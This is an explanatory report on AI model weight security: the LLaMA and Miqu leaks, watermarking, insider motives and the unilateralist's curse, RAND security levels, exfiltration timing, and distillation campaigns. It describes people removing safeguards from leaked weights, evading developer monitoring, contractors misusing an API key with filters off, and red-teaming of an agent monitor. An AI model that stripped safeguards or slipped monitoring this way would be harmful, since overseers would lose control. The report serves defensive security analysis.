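Three months later, on 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company should have known LLaMA would spread. They were the senior Democrat and Republican on a subcommittee for technology law. They accused Meta of releasing the model with few protections and no meaningful assessment of the risks. ChatGPT refused a request to write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it. The senators asked how many researchers had received the weights, what Meta had done to stop them from passing the files on, and whether it had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own computers instead.

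The letter also acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few large firms from dominating the field. Open-source advocates still saw the letter as a threat, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Zuckerberg declined to comment, though Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science.

The senators were right that the leak was foreseeable, because Meta had given complete copies of the model to many people and relied mainly on a licence to keep them from sharing it. The senators had much weaker evidence of harm. Their main example of how people had used LLaMA was automated conversation on the dating app Tinder, and most of their other warnings concerned what criminals might do later. We can infer little from this about a leak today, because LLaMA could not do what Mythos can.

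By April 2024, Meta had published the weights of two further generations, Llama 2 and Llama 3, under its own licences instead of moving to hosted access. The leak may have made that decision easier, but Meta also had a commercial reason, because its chief AI scientist, according to the senators' letter, regarded open models as key to the company's success.

### Miqu

Mistral was one of the companies that built on Llama 2. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face without explanation, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People who tested the model found that it came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark, and they suspected that its name stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantizing a model means storing its weights as less precise numbers, so that it fits on cheaper computers with some loss of quality.

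Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked the model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. He described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked copy was quantized and watermarked.

Mensch responded by proposing a change to the model's page with the comment that the poster "might consider attribution", as The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported. He didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the model. The joke carried little risk for Mistral, because it had better models by then and its reputation depended partly on giving weights away. Most users in the discussion that followed, *Might consider attribution*, praised Mistral, and many asked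 for the original, more precise weights. One objected that Mistral might have held back an early-access model because of flaws outsiders couldn't know about. Mistral has kept open models at the centre of its business, according to Contrary Research's *Mistral AI*, and sells customers the ability to run models on their own machines. Both Meta and Mistral kept releasing weights after their leaks, on terms they chose.

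### What a watermark can do

A developer can watermark weights with small changes that it can later recognize but that barely affect the model's answers. If each customer gets a different pattern, the developer can trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it. Mensch didn't explain how Mistral's watermark worked, or whether the company used it to trace the leak. The download link in the LLaMA torrent accidentally served a similar purpose.

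A developer that identifies a leaked copy can end a customer's contract, sue, or prove to a hosting site that a renamed model is its own. The prospect of being caught may also deter a customer's employees from leaking. But a watermark does not restore any of the four powers of control over the leaked copy.

The watermark may not last either. Some Miqu users wondered whether quantization had removed it. Another replied that Mistral had distributed the quantized version, in which case the watermark was presumably designed to survive that step. Others had already converted the model back to a more precise number format, which makes further training easier but does not recover the quality lost in quantization. Each conversion or round of fine-tuning could weaken a watermark, depending on its design. Two customers who compared their copies might also find where the watermarks differ.

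Some developers watermark a model's output instead, for instance by adjusting its word choices to form a pattern that a detector can find. If separate software adds this pattern, a leaker can leave that software out, like any other safeguard outside the weights.

### Why people leak

The precautions that work against a leak depend on why someone would leak. A careless recipient intends little harm and may not think about the consequences. The Miqu leaker, whom Mensch called over-enthusiastic, seems close to this type, though posting a customer's model on a public site was deliberate. Carelessness can also expose information without exposing a model. In March 2026 an accidental data leak revealed that Anthropic was testing Mythos before announcing it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Rivals could learn from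 the leak that the model existed, but it did not let them run it. Better file handling, fewer copies and hosted access all reduce the risk of careless leaks.

An insider seeking profit has a reason to sell the weights quietly to one buyer, perhaps a foreign intelligence service, because the price falls if everyone has them. A developer can respond with background checks, alerts for large file transfers and the threat of prosecution. Watermarks help only if the developer can examine the buyer's copy, which may never appear in public.

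An insider may also leak because they believe it is dangerous for one company or country to control a powerful technology alone. Such a person is not tempted by money, and the risk of prison may not deter them. The LLaMA leaker's motive is unknown, and Mensch's description of the Miqu leaker does not suggest a motive this serious. The best-known example of such a leak comes from nuclear weapons.

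### Ted Hall and the fear of a monopoly

Theodore Hall was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, when he contacted a Soviet agent in 1944. He gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb later dropped on Nagasaki, and about methods of purifying plutonium, according to Nuclear Museum's *Theodore Hall*. He never stood trial. In 1997, he told his biographers in written statements that he had worried about "an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war, but he did not admit to any specific act of espionage, according to Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*. Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall* quotes his wife recalling a similar explanation from 1947, that he had feared the United States might become "a very reactionary power" and use its monopoly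 to dictate to the rest of the world.

An AI insider could make the same argument. Suppose a company, or the government that directs it, is about to gain a system that lets it overpower every rival, and its rivals know too little to respond. Courts and voters can correct most abuses of power, but they may be too slow here, or the abuser may use the system to get around them. Such a monopoly could be as irreversible as a leak. If a second party had the same system, each would have to take the other into account, and the insider may be one of the few people who can make that happen. An insider who obeyed company policy would then also be making a choice that harms people.

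Hall's defenders believe he and his colleague Klaus Fuchs, who also passed secrets to the Soviet Union, achieved this. In ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024), Dave Lindorff, who wrote a sympathetic book about Hall, argues that the spies made mutual deterrence possible and that the United States would otherwise have destroyed the Soviet Union to keep it from getting the bomb. No one can test this directly. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until the first Soviet test in 1949 and did not attack, although its arsenal was small for much of that time.

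At least in Fuchs's case, an attempt to balance the two powers also helped to speed up the race between them. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and the revelations influenced President Truman's order a few weeks later for an all-out programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Hall could not control what he had started either. He wrote that he had expected "a very limited contact" with the Soviet agent, "but it was not to be".

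Leaking weights to the public is a weaker remedy for a monopoly than what Hall did. He gave information to one state, which still needed an enormous industrial effort to build a bomb and which the United States could threaten in return. Anyone with enough computing power can run public weights, including people whom nobody can identify or deter. The leak also may not end the monopoly, because the developer still has its researchers, data and computers and can train a better model, as Mistral had already done when Miqu appeared. An insider could avoid some of these problems by giving the weights to one rival, but would have to trust that rival.

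### The unilateralist's curse

Even an insider with good motives and a sensible argument has to consider how many other people could make the same decision. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any member of a group can act alone and everyone bears the result. They assume that all the members want what is best for everybody, but that each has an imperfect estimate of whether the action would help. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group, and a harmful action goes ahead if even one person wrongly expects it to help.

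Suppose that 20 employees can copy a model's weights, that a leak would do more harm than good, and that each employee has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite and leaking. Each has a 95% chance of holding back. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one leaks is about 64%. In general, for N people who each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance of a leak is

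P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With five employees the chance would be 23%, and with 100 it would be over 99%. No one in the example is greedy or unusually foolish. A company can therefore reduce the danger by giving fewer people access, even if it trusts them all. It can also require two people to approve any copying. The chance that at least two of the 20 make the mistake is about 26%, and those two would still have to learn that they agreed.

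The calculation assumes that employees make their mistakes independently, but colleagues read the same documents, hear the same arguments and are often hired for similar views. If they all thought alike, either everyone would make the mistake or no one would, and the chance of a leak would be 5% rather than 64%. A real company probably falls somewhere in between. The 5% chance of each employee making the mistake is also invented, and many people who believe a leak would be beneficial will never act on that belief, for fear of losing their jobs or going to prison.

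Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can share information and try to agree, or each can raise the bar for acting. One version of their model measures the estimated benefit in units of the typical error. If only one person is able to act, that person should do so whenever the estimate is above zero. With two people, each should wait for an estimate of 0.54, and with four, an estimate of 1. A person can also defer to a law, a vote or an imagined vote among everyone able to act, while continuing to disagree.

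If 19 colleagues with the same access have decided against leaking, an insider using the second method could ask what they might have noticed. Hall could have found support among his colleagues for his fear of an American monopoly, but much less for leaking as the remedy. Niels Bohr, Leo Szilard and Joseph Rotblat, all more experienced physicists, shared that fear, according to the history site Bunk. Bohr took his concerns to President Roosevelt, and Rotblat left the project.

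### When everyone keeps quiet

A group can also be wrong to keep a secret. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that showed how badly the war was going. Bostrom and colleagues concede that most people with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so Ellsberg would have lost an imagined vote among them. They suggest that the vote might include outsiders affected by the decision. Including outsiders strengthens the case for Ellsberg's leak, but it also makes it easier for a would-be leaker to imagine a public that agrees with them.

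The formula cannot explain this kind of silence. If a disclosure would do good and 20 people judge it independently, at least one of them is very likely to speak up. Groups stay silent because their members share loyalties, fear punishment or benefit from the secret, all of which the formula leaves out. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that such pressures already make people too reluctant to act alone, and that a general rule of conformity would make things worse. A reader adds that many of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in the conduct the papers exposed, so it is doubtful that they were judging the common good. Employees with shares in an AI company may have a similar conflict of interest. But the essay accepts that particular caution is warranted in areas such as weapons technology, and the weights of a model that can attack computer networks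 plausibly fall into that category.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that the warning calls for extra caution when there are no later safeguards. A chemist who finds a promising drug can go ahead despite doubts, because later trials will catch most mistakes. Armstrong thinks such safeguards are likely to be missing for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three groups. His reasoning also fits a leak of weights, since no later review can recall the files.

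An employee who believes that a company is hiding a danger, or helping someone to seize power, can take the evidence to a regulator, a legislator or a court instead of leaking the model. That starts an inquiry, so the employee doesn't decide alone for everyone. If the employee is wrong, the investigator can close the case, and no weights have been released. Whistleblowers need legal protection against dismissal and lawsuits, and whoever receives the evidence needs enough expertise and authority to act.

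This works less well when the insider fears a government monopoly. Roosevelt heard Bohr out and still kept the bomb secret from the Soviet Union. An AI employee who distrusted both the company and the executive branch would need a channel to someone independent of both, such as a court or an opposition member of a legislative committee with the power to demand documents. Without one, the insider has roughly the same choices Hall had: stay silent, resign or leak.

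## Stolen weights: what a state would need and what it would gain

A foreign intelligence service can break into a developer's network, bribe an employee or get an agent hired, rather than wait for an insider like Hall to volunteer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists the ways to steal a model's weights, estimates which attackers could use each one, and describes the protection a developer would need against them.

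### RAND's five attackers and five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They collected 38 attack methods and searched for a real case of each. They kept a method with no public case only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several said attackers had already used it in secret.

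The methods of stealing weights fall into nine categories. Four cover fairly ordinary break-ins: running unauthorized code, misusing existing logins, undermining the system that checks logins, and bypassing the main defences. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, unusual routes to data or networks (such as eavesdropping), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

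The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation using each method was to succeed against an average technology company. They scored each method separately for five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). Each security level is the protection that would probably stop one class and all the weaker ones.

| Attacker class | Typical attackers | Security level |
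|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state cyber organizations in their standard operations | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable state organizations in top-priority operations | SL5 |

A company can reach SL1 largely by buying modern commercial products and configuring them sensibly. SL2 requires good practice everywhere, including storing weights only on servers and tracking every copy. At SL3, the developer must assume that an attacker is already inside. The developer reduces the number of people who can access the weights and requires them to use software that makes copying difficult.

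Stopping the strongest states would require measures that hardly any company uses, such as completely isolated networks and special hardware that runs a model without exposing its weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that these might take about five years to develop and deploy. It also judged that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. Developers that sell hosted access need that connection, so they cannot simply take the model offline.

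These levels rest on expert judgment, and the experts agreed more about criminals than about states. RAND gave several reasons to think it had underestimated the danger. States develop methods that outsiders discover only years later, and they can reuse tools built for other espionage at little extra expense. The scores also describe a single operation. If one attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 65%.

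### Where the developers stand

Anthropic adopted its current security standard, ASL-3, in May 2025 and described the standard's limits in a risk report in August 2026. According to a security blogger's review, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 can stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws, and it says no frontier developer can currently stop them.

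That description sounds close to SL3, though it may fall slightly short, because RAND's SL3 is also meant to stop many insiders. Outside assessments are similar. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or below SL3 (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* noted that the rating came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, told the Financial Times on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The unnamed sources matter less for Anthropic than for OpenAI because of Anthropic's own admission.

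Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone gets access, and hourly logins for privileged accounts. The public version of its report redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six. This is sensible, since a list of exceptions would help a thief, but it means outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder. It runs its models on computers from several cloud providers, some with better security than others. This means that some people Anthropic does not employ could also help a thief.

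Anthropic's report also describes an incident that was probably the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview reported in the news in April. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and had access for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took any weights, and a quick response could not have undone such a theft.

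### Getting a terabyte out of the building

Weights have one property that helps the defender: the files are enormous. A developer can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold them, so that a theft over the network takes long enough for someone to notice. For a model with P parameters, stored at b bytes each, the time in seconds to send the weights over a connection of R bits per second is

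t = 8Pb / R

The 8 is there because a byte contains eight bits. A model with 1 trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte. A thief who first quantizes it to half a byte per parameter has half as much data to move.

| Outgoing connection | One byte per parameter | Half a byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megabits per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
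| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |

At 100 megabits per second, a thief could start copying the file on Saturday morning and finish before staff returned on Monday. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take three months, giving the security team more time to spot it. If the team caught it after 30 days, the thief would have about a third of the file, which would not normally run as a working model.

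But a commercial model also has to send answers to its customers. If 100,000 people are receiving answers at the same time, each at 50 tokens per second and about four bytes per token, the service must send 160 megabits per second. A limit of 1 megabit per second on the whole service would shut it down.

The developer could instead apply the limit to each server. If one server handles 500 of those customers, their answers take up 0.8 megabits per second, which fits under a limit of 1 megabit per second. But the service needs 200 servers, each with its own copy of the weights. A thief who controlled all of them could take a different part of the file from each. The thief would have the complete model in a little over two days, using only the spare 0.2 megabits per second on each server. The developer therefore also has to monitor the total data leaving all the servers, and to keep one break-in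 from spreading to every machine.

Network limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. RAND's SL3 therefore includes guards or locks at the data centre and regular searches for unauthorised devices.

### What the thief gets and still lacks

To run a stolen model, a thief with the weights also needs the model's architecture, meaning the way its calculations fit together, and enough computing power, according to RAND. An expert may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a leading model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens. A state could easily afford the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for each simulated attack, which would cost about $500 at RAND's figure and between $2,500 and $12,500 at Anthropic's own prices for Mythos Preview.

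Like anyone who holds the weights, the thief can remove the safeguards and escape the developer's monitoring. That monitoring matters because, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attackers only by looking across many requests over time.

A state that steals a model does not get the developer's chips, which limits how widely it could use the model. A few hundred chips might support a team of hackers, but a public service for millions of people takes far more. The state also lacks the staff who built the model and the training data they used. If the developer fixes a flaw or adds a skill in the next version, the state would have to make the same improvement to its copy itself.

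In terms of the four powers, the thief can run and change its copy and decide who else gets one. The developer keeps its powers over the original but has none over the copy.

### How long a stolen lead lasts

Suppose a state had copied Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic released Mythos 5 nine weeks later, so the state would have matched Anthropic only until June, though it would have kept its advantage over everyone else for longer.

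The thief's head start, like Glasswing's, would last only until others caught up. If open-weight models kept to their usual lag, one of similar general ability would appear four to seven months after the theft. Anthropic's forecast implies a longer advantage in hacking, with many other companies reaching the Mythos class 8 to 14 months after the theft.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that stolen weights would gain a state about half a year in general ability and up to a year or so in the skill it would most want. The ai.rud.is review suggests a smaller gain. It judged in August that the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 was already as capable as Mythos 5, but gave no test results.

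The gain also depends on how good the thief's own models are. In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described Chinese open-weight models as performing near the frontier, though it attributed much of that progress to capabilities extracted from American models. A state whose companies are six months behind gains at most about six months by stealing the weights. If a limit on outgoing data makes the theft take three months, the state loses half of that gain before it can run the copy, so the limit can be worth having even if it never catches anybody.

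A state could keep some of the gains from a stolen model even after it lost its lead. It could use six months with a superior model to find vulnerabilities and save them for later, or to break into networks and stay there. It might also be able to read encrypted messages. According to Gupta, US officials disclosed in late 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed software that could break some encryption standards. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If a stolen model could decrypt those messages, the thief would still have their contents after others caught up. No such use is known so far, and officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread.

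### Ideas are harder to guard than weights

A thief who wants to build the next model needs to know how the developer improves its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to this knowledge. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An example would be a training method that gets the same result with half the chips.

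Such improvements halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a model that cost $400 million in computing to train would cost about $100 million 16 months later, at constant prices. A state that stole the insights behind these improvements could make every model it trained afterwards cheaper or better, while stolen weights would give it only one model.

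The insights are also much easier to carry away. A researcher might explain one in a page of notes, or about 3,000 bytes of text. Under the 1 megabit per second limit, a terabyte of weights takes 93 days to send, while that page takes a fortieth of a second. The researcher could also just remember it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways insights can get out. Their experts thought even weak attackers could exploit careless conversations, conference talks and social contact.

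A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing up the insights so that each employee knows only some of them. They propose five security levels for insights, which add to the levels for weights. The lower levels are mostly good practices that many developers may already follow. The top two could require shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

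The best-documented theft of AI secrets so far was of this kind. On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages about the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models. Meanwhile, he was secretly working with two technology companies in China, one of which he founded.

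Prosecutors said that Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He also had a colleague scan his badge at a Google office while he was in China, so that he seemed to be at work. As plain text, 2,000 pages would take less than a minute to upload over a 1-megabit connection.

Ding's case shows that a trusted employee of one of the world's best-defended technology companies could copy its secrets for almost a year. However, he took no model weights, and his conviction does not show that the Chinese government sent him. An economic espionage conviction requires only that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

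### What the lack of known thefts can show

On 30 September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead by stealing one advanced model, as Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* for Reuters. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded to Reuters.

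Alper added that few cases of stolen weights were known. Known thefts by states may be even fewer. In 2024 RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited news reports about LLaMA and Miqu, both of which leaked through people who had permission to use them.

The lack of reported thefts is reassuring only to the extent that the public would be likely to hear about one. Suppose someone initially sees a 50% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model. If the public would have a 90% chance of learning about such a theft, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 9%. If the chance of learning about it were only 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

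For states, the lower detection rate looks more realistic. RAND reported that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of its national security experts said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that did discover a theft would have commercial reasons to keep it quiet, and its government might ask it to. The lack of public reports is better evidence that no one has stolen weights for publicity or ransom, because those thieves have to reveal the theft.

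It is also possible that no state has yet tried very hard to steal a model's weights. Until recently, a stolen model would have given an intelligence service little more than a better chatbot, and training on a model's answers was an easier way to copy its abilities. Anthropic expects stealing weights to become relatively more attractive as developers check their customers more closely and make their models' answers less useful for copying.

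### The Shadow Brokers

Past thefts of hacking tools give some idea of what rivals might do with a stolen model. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to release and offer for sale tools it had somehow obtained from the NSA. On 14 April 2017 it published a collection that included EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows that let an attacker take over a computer across a network. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organizations had not installed it.

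Four weeks later, on 12 May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers and lock their files for ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted roughly a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts, and the health department later estimated the cost to the service at £92 million. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

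NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It then spread through company networks using EternalBlue and other techniques, destroying data and crippling the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among others. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and Britain attributed the attack to the Russian military.

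Within 11 weeks of publication, according to those governments, two rivals of the United States had used an American tool to attack hospitals and companies around the world. The NSA could not recall it. RAND lists US intelligence agencies among the organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, which suggests how difficult it is for AI companies to prevent such breaches.

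In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group which others have linked to China had used versions of NSA tools in March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published theirs. The public had not known about this until Symantec's report. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack, in which case it did not need to steal the original files.

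EternalBlue is an imperfect comparison for stolen weights. It was a small, finished weapon that ran on any computer, whereas a frontier model needs expensive chips and someone to direct it. The Shadow Brokers published their tools, while a state that stole weights would probably keep them to itself. Most of the damage in 2017 came after publication, so the case is a better guide to a leak than to a secret theft. NotPetya would also have done serious damage without EternalBlue, because it had other ways to spread.

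In another respect, the comparison makes stolen weights look too safe. EternalBlue became less useful each time somebody updated a computer, because the patch closed the flaw it depended on. Patches don't have that effect on a model that finds new flaws. Defenders can only repair the flaws faster, preferably with a better model of their own.

### The price of strict security

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "could do a lot more" and that the government should require it. But Rosen, who also wants stronger defences, warned that protecting against states by isolating systems and limiting employees' access could slow the development of AI models.

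Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its closest foreign rival, and stricter security slows its research by 10%. It loses a little over a month of progress each year, while a theft of the weights could erase as much as the whole six-month lead at once. On these invented figures, the security is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points. A developer that already expects few serious attempts would find that hard to achieve. This calculation covers only the race between the two companies. It leaves out the harm a thief could do with an unguarded model, which strengthens the case for security, and delays to useful products and safety research, which weaken it.

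A company that cuts the number of people with access from 100 to 20 has fewer potential thieves and leakers, but also fewer people who might notice that managers are hiding a danger. This drawback of secrecy is harder to measure in months. Dividing the project into compartments makes it worse, because an employee who sees only one part may not understand what the whole is for.

Outsiders help with security too. In early 2026 a staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A company that gave outsiders no access would have had to find these weaknesses itself or wait for an attacker to find them.

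Developers can ease this conflict for weights by letting evaluators examine a model without being able to copy it. An evaluator can put thousands of questions to the model, with its safeguards off if necessary. RAND's SL3 already requires the developer's own researchers to work through similarly restricted software. Algorithmic insights are harder to protect during an inspection, because an inspector who checks how a company trains its models has to learn its methods. The company would need to vet a small number of inspectors and trust them.

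The highest levels of protection would also bring developers closer to their governments. Rosen argued that the companies need classified threat assessments and specialist help, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concluded that some measures may be impossible without government involvement. In its study of weights, RAND mostly assumed that the thief is foreign, but warned that a developer would find it much harder to protect weights in a country whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. A company that relied on officials to vet its staff and guard its buildings would have little protection if those officials wanted the weights. Anthropic's disputes with the US government in 2026 show that such a relationship can deteriorate quickly.

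A developer does not have to apply the strictest security to every model, or to any model forever. RAND saw no value in guarding individual copies of a model once its weights are public, and suggested that the right level of security depends partly on whether others can get similar abilities elsewhere. If a developer's lead over open models lasts six months to a year, the strictest rules could apply to its newest models and relax as open models catch up. Insights may need protection for longer, because a good training method can remain useful for several generations of models.

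## Copying a model through its answers: the distillation campaigns

A rival can copy some of an AI model's abilities without stealing its weights, by collecting enough of the answers the model gives customers and training its own model on them. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese AI companies of doing this to American models on a huge scale.

### How distillation works

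In distillation, a model called the student is trained on the answers of another model, called the teacher. Suppose a company wants its student to write better code. It collects prompts, perhaps 50,000 programming problems, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if that is available. It then runs the code, throws out the answers that fail, and fine-tunes the student on the rest.

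During fine-tuning, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. For each token, the training program works out a penalty from p, the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. For an answer of T tokens, the total penalty is

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

The penalty is 2.3 if the student gave the right token a 10% chance, but only 0.1 if it gave it a 90% chance. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty. Over many examples, the student can learn the teacher's methods as well as its wording.

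The teacher can also grade answers that the student writes. Training then pushes the student towards answers with high grades.

Small collections of a model's answers can be useful for training another model, as Stanford's Alpaca showed in 2023. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026). In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and further trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples.

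Reasoning in mathematics and programming transfers well, partly because the answers show the working and the copier can check them. DeepSeek measured this in its 2025 paper on R1, a reasoning model that it distilled into smaller open-weight models. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on examples from R1, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size by trial and error, without R1's answers, the model solved only 47%. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 28.9%, so a small model can learn only part of what R1 can do. DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could see all of its reasoning, whereas an outside customer usually can't see all of a model's reasoning.

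Knowledge transfers less well, because a student learns few facts from answers that never mention them. Refusals may not transfer either. If the copier asks only about programming, the teacher has little reason to refuse, and the copier can delete any refusals before training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports from the company's own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, but it gives no measurements. If this is right, a developer can't protect its most dangerous capabilities from copying just by blocking questions about them.

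### The accusations

OpenAI told members of the House select committee on China in February 2026 that it had evidence of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distill American models, according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic published a more detailed accusation on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the campaigns broke its regional rules as well as its terms on training rival models.

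Anthropic identified the developers from IP addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases information from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched details of the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Among other things, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers and to write versions of politically sensitive replies that would pass Chinese censorship.

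The White House followed on 23 April with a memo from Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy. He wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems" by foreign entities based mainly in China. He named no companies and promised to share information with American developers. He conceded that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

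On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, the company accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of generating 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through nearly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

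In an advisory on 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, then also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. CyberScoop quoted the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

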